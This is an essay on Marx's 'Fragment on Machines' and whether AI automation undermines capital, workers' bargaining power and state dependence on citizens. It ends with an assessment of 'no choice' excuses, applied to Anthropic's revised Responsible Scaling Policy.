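The argument is in Marx's *Grundrisse*, in a passage now known as the "Fragment on Machines". Marx starts from the difference between a tool and a machine. Cloth from a hand loom depends on the weaver's skill, whereas in a mill the skill is in the machinery and the worker only watches over it and prevents interruptions. Marx says skill usually moves from worker to machinery in stages. Owners divide a craft into simple operations, the workers' movements become increasingly mechanical, and eventually a machine can take over.

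A steam loom also embodies much knowledge of mechanics and metallurgy that its owner never paid for. Marx called social knowledge that has become a direct force of production the "general intellect", a phrase he wrote in English and used only once. According to *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, he was echoing a British campaign for popular education, which a London magazine had endorsed in 1828 for the good of the "general intellect of the country".

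As machinery improves, output depends less on how long people work and more on the state of science. But owners still make their profit from surplus labour. Marx calls capital "the moving contradiction" because it reduces labour time to a minimum while keeping labour time as the only measure and source of wealth. He argues that once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, labour time can no longer be its measure, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". He expected people to gain from this. He quotes the claim, from an 1821 pamphlet, that a nation is truly wealthy when people work six hours a day instead of twelve.

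### A hundred hours, then fifty, then five

Suppose workers in an economy make a single good, which they also live on, and earn half a unit of it for every hour they work. The table leaves out the value that materials and machines pass on to the product, because that value isn't new.

| Hours worked | Units made | Labour in each unit | New value | Wages, in hours | Surplus, in hours | Surplus, in units |
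|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 hour | 100 hours | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 200 | 15 minutes | 50 hours | 6.25 | 43.75 | 175 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 18 seconds | 5 hours | 0.01 | 4.99 | 997.5 |

Between the first row and the last, output rises tenfold and new value falls by 95 per cent. The surplus falls only slightly at first. In the second row workers do half as much labour, but the goods they live on have become so cheap that owners keep seven-eighths of each hour instead of half. By the third row surplus value has nearly run out despite the high output, and owners can gain almost nothing more by taking a larger share. They already keep nearly all of the five hours, and would gain only 45 seconds of labour if the workers gave up their wages altogether.

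The last column shows that, after paying wages, owners have about twenty times as many goods as they started with. An owner who wanted goods would see no crisis, so the breakdown depends on Marx's claims that capitalists accumulate value and that only labour creates value.

The fall in total value also depends on labour falling across the whole economy. If the people who used to work the other 95 hours find jobs making something new, total value doesn't shrink. Economists have long expected this, because cheaper goods leave buyers with money to spend on other things. Moraitis, in *Secular Immiseration*, defends Marx by arguing that rapid productivity growth both removes jobs and slows the growth that would replace them. He expects work to become steadily less secure and doubts that a single wave of machines will abolish it.

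### The general intellect in people's heads

Some Italian Marxists read the Fragment more hopefully. In the 1960s, members of the *operaismo* (workerism) movement argued that workers' struggles caused industrial change and that owners introduced machines in response. One of them, Romano Alquati, studied the Olivetti computer factory and noticed how much information workers supplied through the small judgements they made all day.

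The post-operaists, who developed these ideas further from the 1970s, thought Marx was wrong to locate the general intellect in machinery. Paolo Virno extended it to the knowledge that people use when they communicate and think together, which no owner can install in a factory. Maurizio Lazzarato used the term "immaterial labour" for work that produces the informational and cultural content of goods, including the shaping of tastes and opinions, which people often don't regard as work. Antonio Negri concluded that labour time could no longer measure value, since nobody can say when such work begins or ends.

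On the post-operaist view, people in much of the economy now organise their own cooperation, and capital lives on it as a parasite. For example, cyclists on an online forum answer one another's questions about repairs. A company owns the site and sells advertising on it, but it didn't teach the members about gears and doesn't tell them what to write, and they could move to another site tomorrow. Negri and Michael Hardt have called on workers to appropriate fixed capital, meaning machinery and other lasting equipment, because they think it is already inseparable from people's own minds and bodies.

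*Beyond the Fragment* (2017) disputes the claim that a "crisis of measurability" shows communism is emerging. It treats value as a social form that rests on antagonistic relations between people, so a change in the kind of work they do can't abolish it. The forum illustrates this fairly well. A member may be unable to count the hours she spends helping other cyclists, but she does it in the evening because she has a job during the day. The feminist writer Silvia Federici adds that technology has barely automated housework and care, so she looks for emancipation elsewhere.

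AI creates a further difficulty for the post-operaists, who expected workers to become independent of capital. Companies have trained language models on enormous numbers of online texts, and a cyclist can now ask a chatbot about her gears without visiting the forum. The knowledge that forum members shared has become part of a company's equipment, which is where Marx originally placed such knowledge. Nick Dyer-Witheford, a Canadian scholar of Marx and digital technology, told Justie in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism* that AI is expanding "capital's autonomization from the human". He thinks capital is becoming independent of workers instead.

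### Why Marx dropped the argument

Heinrich (2013), in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that Marx, who never published the Fragment, had good reason to abandon its conclusion. When a world economic crisis began in 1857, Marx expected it to bring revolution and worried that he would finish his book too late, so he was ready to believe that capitalism was about to collapse. The crisis soon ended, and capitalism emerged stronger.

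Heinrich finds a gap at every step of Marx's argument. Marx assumes that machines will go on replacing direct labour without limit. But if a machine costs £10,000 and makes 10,000 pieces before it wears out, it adds £1 to the cost of each piece, so an owner won't buy it to save 80p of labour per piece. Direct labour was also never the only source of useful wealth, since the soil contributes to a harvest. If Marx meant value rather than useful wealth, the labour of the people who built the machine counts too, however few people work beside it. Heinrich also sees no reason why production would collapse even if labour time did become a poor measure.

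The eighteenth-century French economist François Quesnay asked why capitalists, who care only about exchange value, keep trying to lower the exchange value of what they sell. Marx answers in *Capital* that they care about the surplus value in a product, and the improvements that make it cheaper can also increase that surplus.

This explains why each owner moves down the rows of the table, but the total surplus still falls to five hours once they have all done so. Heinrich's point about the builders of machines is a better defence, but it works only while people build the machines. If machines also built the machines, mined the ore and designed the replacements, there would be no labour left to count. Marx's argument was therefore a poor forecast for the steam-driven mills of his time, but Heinrich's criticism of it is much weaker against full automation.

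In a 2013 essay on the general intellect, the American philosopher Tony Smith argued against Virno that widely shared knowledge already mattered in Marx's day, and that capitalism still restricts it. However, Moraitis quotes Smith's later view that technological change is producing "a serious social crisis in wage labour as a social form".

Postone valued the Fragment more than Heinrich does because it clearly distinguishes value from material wealth. He agreed with the post-operaists that labour time had become an absurd measure of what people could produce, but he thought it still governed their lives. His treadmill has no built-in end. In his reading, the gap grows between the lives people could lead with their productive power and the lives they have to lead while wealth takes the form of value.

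### Whether a machine can create value

The breakdown argument assumes that machines add no new value. In the Fragment, Marx defended this assumption against the Earl of Lauderdale, a Scottish economist who thought machinery was a source of value in its own right. Marx held that a machine raises the value of a product in only two ways. It passes on the value of the labour used to make it, and it lets workers produce what they live on in less time, so that more of the working day is surplus labour. He quoted the English radical Thomas Hodgskin, who said that a road-builder may share in the profits of a road-user, but the road itself cannot.

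Hodgskin's remark is about who can claim a share, whereas critics of Marx concentrate on what causes the profit. A reader's letter in Cosmonaut, *A Reconsideration of Surplus Value, Machines, and Profit* (2022), reports the economist Steve Keen's complaint that Marx merely assumed machines add no more value than they contain. Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, answers such critics by arguing that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit. But in a passage quoted in Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he concedes that an economy's costs can be measured in oil, corn or energy as well as in labour, and that one can speak of surplus oil value in the same way. This is close to Roemer's objection, and it means that arithmetic alone can't justify giving labour a special place.

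The American philosopher George Caffentzis tried to justify labour's special place without appealing to any skill that machines lack. In "Why Machines Cannot Create Value", an essay in *In letters of blood and fire* (2013), he argues that labour creates value because workers can refuse to perform it. A loom can break down, but it can't go on strike. A chatbot that turns down a request because its developers trained it to isn't withholding its labour in this sense either. The argument has the advantage that better AI wouldn't refute it. But while refusal explains why owners need foremen and wage bargains, it's harder to see why a company whose machines never refuse couldn't make a profit.

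In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff consider whether an AI could count as labour. Dyer-Witheford explains to Justie that Marx knew only machinery that needed crowds of workers to run it, so he could treat machines as "dead labour" that living people set in motion. An AI able to learn any job would make machines harder to distinguish from workers. Marx defined labour power as the mental and physical capabilities that a person uses to produce things, and such an AI might meet that definition except for the word "person".

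But a wage worker must also own her labour power and have to sell it to live. A company that owns an AI outright has bought equipment, as a planter did when he bought slaves. If the AI instead owned itself and had to hire itself out to pay for the computers it ran on, its employer could profit from its labour as the pottery owner did from his workers'.

So the same program could translate the same contract and create value in one case but not in the other. Marx says something similar about people. A man who cooks for his family creates no value, but he does if a restaurant employs him to cook the same meal. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) describes human-level AI as "both a worker and an owner", a status that would require changes in law as well as in technology. Companies have little reason to want those changes while they can own the systems and pay them nothing.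 An AI is therefore likely to remain a machine in Marx's sense, however capable it becomes.

### Where an AI company's income comes from

If machines create no value, the large profits of a company with few employees need explaining. *Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025), a lecture by an Italian philosopher of technology, attributes the income of AI companies largely to monopoly rent, meaning payment for access to something that others need and can't easily get elsewhere. AI companies charge for access to a model of knowledge that a whole society produced. When a translation agency pays £200,000 a year for an AI system, the money comes out of a surplus that workers produced somewhere else, and the AI company takes a share of it as a landlord would from a tenant.

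This is consistent with Marx, but it makes his theory very hard to test. Whenever an automated company makes money, a Marxist can say that people elsewhere did the work. Only an economy without workers could settle the question. Pasquinelli quotes Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, who thought capitalism had an "absolute inner limit" at that point, because eliminating living labour reduces the total surplus that companies and landlords can divide.

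Pasquinelli doubts that AI is moving steadily towards that limit. New systems displace workers but may also require new ones, so he expects a cycle rather than a continuous fall in profit. He also points out that AI models get worse when they train on other models' text, a problem known as model collapse, so developers need a constant supply of new material from people. He takes this as a sign that automation can never fully capture what living workers do.

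Model collapse is real, but it is weak support for so large a conclusion. Developers can keep the older human texts and add to them. In mathematics and programming, they can also train a system on its own answers after checking that they are correct. And developers could still need people's writing without needing to employ them, just as the cyclists on the forum supplied training material for years without anyone hiring them.

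### Profit in an economy without workers

Suppose machines do everything, including mining, repairs and design. An owner begins the year with 1,000 of them and ends it with 1,200, after replacing those that wore out. Her return is 20 per cent, even though the labour value of every machine, and therefore the surplus value, is zero. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made essentially this argument in 1898 to show that profit doesn't logically require labour.

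David Ricardo, the English economist from whom Marx took much of his theory of value, wrote in an 1821 letter that if machinery could do all the work, only capitalists who could buy or hire a machine could consume anything. He didn't expect this to ruin the capitalists. *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* points out that Ricardo blamed falling profits on rising wages and saw no connection with automation.

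Owners in such an economy could still put pressure on one another. Suppose one owner reinvests her whole surplus and her neighbour reinvests half of his. After ten years she has about 6,200 machines and he has about 2,600. He is richer than when he started, and he has lost nothing if land and energy are plentiful. But if they both need the same sites for power stations, she can outbid him, and he has to reinvest more or fall further behind. This assumes that owners can sell to one another without depending on customers who earn wages, and that the machines have more than one owner, since a sole owner would have no competitors.

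A defender of Marx can answer that none of this is capital, because machines that make machines produce useful goods but no value. On this view, the owner has a growing stock of equipment, and calling it profit confuses useful goods with value. That is correct on Marx's definitions, but his followers then face an uncomfortable choice.

If value depends on human labour, full automation ends the rule of capital. But the end of value wouldn't by itself give anyone control of the machines. Marx says in the Fragment that machinery remains useful when it ceases to be capital, and he assumed that emancipated workers would use it. Workers might have taken over mills that couldn't run without them, but it is less clear how people could take over the machines once production no longer required their labour.

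If profit and competition don't need human labour, then Marx's reason for expecting a breakdown fails, and owners could remain under pressure to expand long after people had stopped working. Postone's theory couldn't explain that pressure, because labour time would no longer measure value. Marx's account of competition, in which rivals ruin one another, could still explain it, provided several owners remained and something they all needed was scarce.

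## Whether dependence on workers and consumers restrains capital

Every business and government still depends on people, whether or not capital could one day do without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people more than elections do. Businesses and governments have needed people in four ways, and some of these needs could disappear long before others.

A company that bakes bread for a city has nothing to sell if its bakers stop work. Its customers pay for bread out of their wages, so it would sell little if nobody earned any. The government relies on the same people for taxes and soldiers. The company also relies on its staff to judge small matters that its directors never see, so a baker who finds mould in the flour can refuse to use it.

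A strike hurts the employer who provoked it. If everyone in a city loses their wages, every shop suffers, but no single employer could have prevented that by keeping his own staff. The need for taxes and soldiers restrains the government, and the government may or may not restrain employers.

### Two strikes

At the end of December 1936, workers occupied two General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, that made car bodies. The company had few other places to make them, and its output collapsed within weeks. The governor sent troops to keep order but refused to use them to clear the plants. In February 1937, after 44 days, General Motors recognised the union.

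British coal miners stopped work in March 1984 to prevent pit closures. The government had built up large stocks of coal at the power stations, which also burned more oil, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Britain had no power cuts that winter. The strikers went back after a year without an agreement, and most of the pits later closed.

The miners held out far longer than the car workers but had less power, because the other side had a stock of coal and could manage without their labour. An AI system able to do the strikers' jobs would also let the other side manage without them, but it would not run out as a coal stock does.

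### Labour's share of output

Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70 per cent of output. The two figures overlap because the first measures income and the second measures spending, including what workers spend from their wages. People can also spend pensions, benefits and dividends, so consumption wouldn't necessarily fall to zero if wages did.

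The newest official figure for labour's share is lower, at 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The estimate is preliminary and covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of national output, so it doesn't mean that labour's share has dropped from 60 to 53 per cent.

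FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, shows that workers' share of output fell 1.6 per cent in a year, which implies a drop from about 53.9 to 53.0 per cent. Over that year, hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation and hours worked rose by 0.2 per cent, but output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. Workers therefore earned slightly more in total but received a smaller part of what they produced. The share has drifted down since about 2000, so AI can't have caused most of the decline.

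Consumer spending has barely moved. It was about 68 per cent of American output in 2024.

Labour's share of national income is also an imperfect measure of workers' power. Dockers earn a tiny fraction of that income, yet they can stop much of a country's trade. If ports ran without them, they would lose that power, but labour's share would hardly change.

### Who has lost work so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month until June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could do their tasks and divided the ranking into fifths.

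Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19 per cent below where it would be if it had kept pace, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

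Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab had reached a similar conclusion in 2025, finding that the American mix of occupations was changing only a little faster than in earlier periods of new technology. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours.

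Critics doubt that AI explains even the young workers' losses. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they leave out technology firms. But they also report that some of the gap appeared before ChatGPT, that it narrows when they allow for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys. They don't claim to have measured what AI caused. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says in a review that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain. Brookings' *Research on AI and the Labor Market* describes the field as still at an early stage.

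So far, people in work have kept most of their bargaining power, and pay in the occupations exposed to AI has not fallen noticeably. But an employer that needs fewer workers can hire fewer people instead of dismissing anyone, and people it never hired can't strike.

The effect on judgement inside firms could take longer to appear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people can write down and helps people who have learned from experience. Workers get that experience by starting as beginners, but each firm that stops hiring graduates may hope to recruit people trained by another firm.

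### Who buys if nobody earns

A common objection to predictions of full automation is that companies need customers. If machines do all the work and nobody earns a wage, nobody can buy what the machines make, so owners would have to keep paying people somehow.

Capital's dependence on consumers gives no individual firm a reason to keep its staff. A translation agency that replaces forty translators, each on £40,000 a year, saves £1.6 million a year in wages. It loses almost no sales, because translators don't buy much translation. The lost spending falls on supermarkets, landlords and car dealers, who had no say in the decision. If every firm does the same, they may all lose customers.

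The objection would still matter if an economy without wage earners had to collapse, but the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued in 1901 that it did not. He started from Marx's division of production into two departments, one making means of production, such as coal and machines, and the other making consumer goods. When a machine replaces a worker, he argued, sales of bread fall, but sales of machines, fuel and lubricating oil rise. If firms produce everything in the right proportions, nothing goes unsold.

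He took this to its limit in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes at length in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. In it, a single remaining worker runs all the machines, which make new machines and luxuries for the capitalists. If the capitalists prefer to save, the economy makes fewer luxuries and uses coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the mines are exhausted.

### Kautsky's and Luxemburg's replies

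As evidence for his view, Tugan-Baranovsky pointed out that machine-making, mining and similar industries were growing faster than consumer industries. Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of German social democracy, replied in a 1902 review of Tugan-Baranovsky's book that this growth reflected a finer division of labour. Luxemburg quotes the passage in *The Accumulation of Capital*. A peasant household once grew flax and made its own linen. By 1900, hundreds of firms might share in making one shirt, including the makers of the rails and engines that carried raw cotton to port. An old industrial country may make mostly machines while the shirts are made elsewhere, so it can seem to produce machines for their own sake.

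Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary, accepted that industries making equipment grow faster than those making consumer goods, but thought this would happen under socialism too, and sooner. Suppose a machine takes 80 hours to build and saves 100 hours of work, for which workers are paid 50 hours' worth of wages. A society that wanted to save labour would use the machine, but a capitalist wouldn't buy it, because it costs more than the wages it saves. She also complained that Tugan-Baranovsky had proved nothing about real economies, because his whole case was Marx's arithmetic with different figures.

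Both replies weaken his evidence, but neither shows that an economy of machines making machines is impossible. Bukharin came closer to arguing that. If coal and iron served only to produce coal and iron, he wrote, the last worker might as well "spit at the ceiling all day long". He pointed out that more machines ordinarily mean far more cloth and beer, which somebody has to buy, and that digging extra fuel takes extra workers.

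Full automation removes the extra miners from this argument, leaving only the objection that such an economy would be pointless. Tugan-Baranovsky answered that capitalism exists to make profits, so if coal and steel are profitable, producing them is as reasonable for a capitalist as producing bread. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki reports this answer in an essay reprinted in *Selected Essays* (Kalecki 1971) and considered it Tugan-Baranovsky's lasting contribution.

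### Consumption at a fifth of output

Suppose an economy without government or foreign trade makes only machines and consumer goods. Every £3 of machines produces £1 of output a year, machines can make either kind of good, and 5 per cent of them wear out annually. Growth needs no extra workers. If *i* is the share of output that goes into new machines, then

next year's output = this year's output × (0.95 + *i*/3)

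At the start, people consume 70 per cent of output. That share falls by five percentage points a year until it reaches 20 per cent.

| Year | Output | Consumer goods | New machines | Consumption's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 149 | 67 | 82 | 45% |
| 10 | 322 | 64 | 257 | 20% |

Output more than triples, while the amount people consume falls by less than a tenth. All of the output is sold, because owners spend on machines what they don't spend on themselves. But the table doesn't separate workers' consumption from owners'. Workers might begin by earning and spending 60, while owners consume 10. If wages have fallen to 5 by the tenth year, owners consume 59, including most of the goods that once went to workers.

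Real economies have moved some way in this direction. In China, household consumption fell from nearly half of output in 2000 to little more than a third in 2010, while the economy grew by about 10 per cent a year. But foreigners bought some of what China made, and Chinese factories still needed workers. The Soviet Union moved the same way before the Second World War, but the state decided how much to invest.

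Kalecki objects that private owners may not buy all those machines. He says Tugan-Baranovsky confused what may happen with what actually happens. An owner orders machines only if he expects to sell what they make. Suppose that in the tenth year owners become nervous and order 193 instead of 257, while people still consume a fifth of total income. Output then falls by a quarter, from 322 to about 241. Owners now have idle machines, which gives them a reason to order even fewer.

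*Short Note on the Supermultiplier* (2020) notes that capitalists could in principle make a tacit pact to keep investing. Kalecki thought that, without such a pact, new inventions would give them some of their reason to invest, because an owner who invests today hopes to have an advantage over those who invested yesterday. He had no confidence that inventions would come fast enough to keep all the machines in use.

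Luxemburg thought capitalism depended on buyers outside it, such as peasants and colonies. Kalecki corrected her on trade, since exports add to demand only if they exceed imports. But he agreed that governments could provide a market by buying weapons. If a government pays for them by borrowing or by taxing profits, it buys goods that owners could not otherwise sell. If it taxes workers, it only replaces their spending with its own.

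An automated economy might therefore suffer bad slumps. But a slump would not force anyone to restore wages. Owners could buy more machines, governments could order weapons, or the economy could stay depressed with most people poorer than before. Governments could also restore sales by giving people money to spend, but that would be a political choice. So demand is probably the weakest of the four restraints.

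### Rulers who live on oil

Oil exporters are the closest real test of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes or most of their work. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, even among countries with similar incomes. He suggested that oil money lets governments tax lightly and spend generously, so people make fewer demands of them, and that it also pays for more police and soldiers.

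Countries with oil might have been undemocratic for other reasons. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen answered that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over oil income that had gone to foreign companies. If they are right, whether rulers receive the oil money matters more than whether their country has oil.

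Norway and Botswana are exceptions. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has put much of the income into a public fund. Botswana has held regular elections since 1966 despite its dependence on diamonds, and in 2024 the party that had always governed lost and handed over power. These cases suggest that earlier institutions can survive a windfall. But Norway still raises most of its budget from ordinary taxes, and both countries still need teachers, engineers and soldiers.

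Qatar is a closer match in one respect, because foreigners make up more than nine-tenths of its workforce. Its rulers hardly need their own citizens' labour, yet they support them generously while giving them little say. Equatorial Guinea also grew rich on oil from the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor. Having few citizens probably makes generosity cheaper, and fear of unrest can encourage it. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in housing, jobs and other benefits.

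Even an oil state can depend heavily on a few workers. Oil had freed the Shah of Iran from needing most Iranians' work, but he still needed the oil workers. In the autumn of 1978, they went on strike against him, and production fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million within weeks. He left the country in January 1979.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this history to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They argue that if AI did the work, governments and companies would have less reason to invest in people, just as rulers have less reason to when their income comes from natural resources. They expect companies to replace junior staff first and then move up the ranks. The ADP records show a similar hiring pattern, though it may have other causes.

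The argument is about incentives, so it doesn't assume that anyone wants people to suffer. It also doesn't predict that everyone will suffer. Qatar's citizens are comfortable, and a government with rich AI companies could afford to make its people comfortable too.

Oil usually belongs to the state, so a ruler who lives on oil income need not serve anyone, but the profits of AI would go first to companies, which the government would have to tax. In 2024, more than four-fifths of American federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, though some of that was tax on investment income. If wages disappeared, the government might come to depend on a few companies instead of millions of workers. It might then serve those companies, because they could threaten to move or to withhold services.

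Drago and Laine's comparison is weaker for countries that already hold free elections, where Norway is the best precedent. But it may understate the danger from police and armies, since rulers of oil states have still needed people to serve in them.

### What ownership and voting could replace

If AI could do every job, people would no longer have power through strikes or refusals to cooperate. Governments would also lose the taxes on wages and no longer need human soldiers. Shares, public funds and benefits could replace wages in giving people money to spend, but they would not let people stop production.

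Alaska shows how much such an income depends on politics. The state has paid every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money to reduce a budget deficit. A candidate who promised full dividends won the next election, but the legislature has usually paid less than the old formula required. Voters had some influence over the payment, but they had no work to withhold when the state cut it.

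Voting can replace much of the restraint that came from dependence on workers and consumers, as long as officials carry out the result. Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic functions of a democratic state, such as collecting taxes, rely on widespread voluntary compliance. A government that could collect its revenue from a few companies and enforce its orders by machine would no longer need that compliance. Keeping human soldiers and officials who have a legal duty to refuse unlawful orders would preserve some of this restraint, but the state would have to pay people it could replace.

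Rising wages would be poor evidence that dependence on workers still restrains capital. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before the last task is automated. Strikes would be a better test. If companies can use AI to keep serving customers for months after their staff walk out, those workers have already lost power, whatever their pay. It would also be a bad sign if a hiring gap spread from people in their early twenties to experienced staff, especially if pay in those jobs began to fall.

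For governments, the clearest sign would be a fall in the share of revenue that comes from taxing people's earnings, followed by cuts to schooling or health care that voters opposed but could not reverse. It would be more serious if a government replaced large numbers of soldiers and police with machines, because it could then also ignore the next election.

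## When "we had no choice" is an excuse

A company that replaces its staff with AI can say that its rivals left it no choice, and so can a government that gives AI control of its weapons. Sometimes this is true, as it largely was for the Staffordshire potters. But people also say it when they had several choices and preferred the one they made.

### What Marx's preface excuses

Marx seems to accept the plea that "we had no choice". In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, he refuses to hold individuals responsible for the social relations that made them what they are, however far they rise above those relations in their own minds. A pottery owner who hates child labour but employs forty children, for example, is still a product of his trade.

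This seems to give powerful people an answer to every complaint. Marx also says that the tendencies of capitalist production work "with iron necessity", so an owner who grew rich by making children work long hours can say that another owner would have made them work just as long.

A Marxist can reply that explaining conduct doesn't excuse it. Marx's theory explains why potteries in general worked children for twelve hours a day. To judge one owner, we also need to know what else he could have done and what it would have cost him. An owner with a valuable patent might have been able to afford a ten-hour day when his neighbour could not.

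Marx limits the excuse in the preface. He says that conditions in German factories were much worse than in English ones because Germany had no Factory Acts. Owners in both countries wanted profit and faced competitors, so the law made much of the difference, and owners could support or oppose it. He also tells the ruling classes that their own interests require them to remove legal obstacles to the workers' development, which suggests he thought they could.

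An owner who kept long hours could therefore say that his rivals left him no choice, but this was a poor excuse for campaigning against a limit that would bind them too. Opponents of the Factory Acts had to claim that the limit would ruin the whole trade. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior argued that cotton mills working eleven and a half hours a day made their entire net profit in the last hour. He treated the cost of cotton as fixed, although a mill that runs for fewer hours uses less cotton. Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours a day in 1847, and the industry kept growing.

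### Young and McKeown on who has to act

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished responsibility from blame. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother whose landlord sells her building to a developer. Sandy finds a flat she can barely afford, but she has spent her savings on a car to get to work and can't pay the three-month deposit. She and her children may become homeless, though the landlord, the developer and her employer have all followed the law and the usual rules.

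Young thinks we should neither look for a culprit here nor call it bad luck. Everyone whose ordinary conduct helps keep the housing market as it is shares a responsibility to help change it. How much they should do depends partly on how much power they have over the process and how much they benefit from it. A developer who advises the city on planning should do more than a tenant in the next building.

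In her foreword to the book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that responsibility can't stay separate from blame for long. If someone had a responsibility to act last year and did nothing, she is now at fault. This seems right, and it weakens a common defence. A company that could have supported a rule two years ago and didn't can't excuse itself today just by pointing out that there is no rule.

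Maeve McKeown, a political theorist, thinks Young is too lenient with the powerful. In *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024), she distinguishes structural injustice that nobody can prevent from injustice that powerful agents could change but don't. Sometimes these agents deliberately maintain the injustice because they gain from it. She thinks powerful agents deserve blame when they could have changed the structure, while ordinary people have a responsibility to organise and pressure them.

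The same injustice can be unavoidable for one actor and avoidable for another. No single potter could end long hours in his trade, but Parliament could have passed an enforceable law decades before it did. McKeown's distinction therefore has to be applied to one actor at a time, and the actor who claims to have had no choice often holds the facts needed to apply it.

### Four tests

Outsiders can still check a good deal. Four tests, which draw on Young and McKeown, use evidence that is often public:

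1. What would the actor lose by departing from the pattern alone?
2. How much slack does it have to bear that loss?
3. Did it help to create the pressure?
4. When someone proposes a rule that would relieve the pressure, does it support the rule or fight it?

The Staffordshire potters have a fairly good excuse. A shorter day would have raised their costs, most of them probably had little room to absorb the increase, and they asked for a law. They had helped to create the pressure by undercutting one another, but no more than anyone else in the trade.

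The first two tests show whether the plea is true, and the other two show how much it excuses if it is. An owner who started a price war may really be unable to end it, but he is partly to blame for being in it. Publicly supporting a rule is good evidence only if the supporter would lose something under it. A large company may welcome paperwork that would ruin its smaller rivals, or praise a bill that it expects to fail.

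### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would have to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim of such policies was to make developers work urgently on safeguards.

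Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped this pledge. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the most advanced models. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

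The old pledge always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, so it was less unconditional than it sounded. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". The second version, in 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows that this condition was in a footnote.

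Many people had understood the pledge as binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him to hold the company to it, unlike any vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust because the company abandoned so many earlier commitments. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

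Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has a significant lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case that its own models are safe and Anthropic can't yet do the same. A close race with one careless rival, the situation in which people worry most about competition, meets neither condition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but leaves that decision to the company's own judgement.

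### Ruinous or pointless

Anthropic's main reason is that stopping alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Futurism quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

The potters claimed that they couldn't afford to stop, whereas Kaplan claims that stopping would do no good. A company can be free to stop and still think it pointless. Kaplan's argument assumes that the rivals who moved ahead would be less careful, and that Anthropic reduces the danger more than it adds to it by staying in the race. Anthropic knows a lot about both questions, but its income depends on how it answers them.

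Anthropic also says a developer that fell behind would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is closer to a plea of compulsion, and the four tests apply to it.

### How the plea does on the tests

The evidence on the cost of departing alone is mixed. In explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) says it introduced its current level of safeguards by itself in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It expects higher levels to be much harder, and cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible". A company with no rivals would face the same limit, so competition explains only why holding back a model until the security exists would be so expensive.

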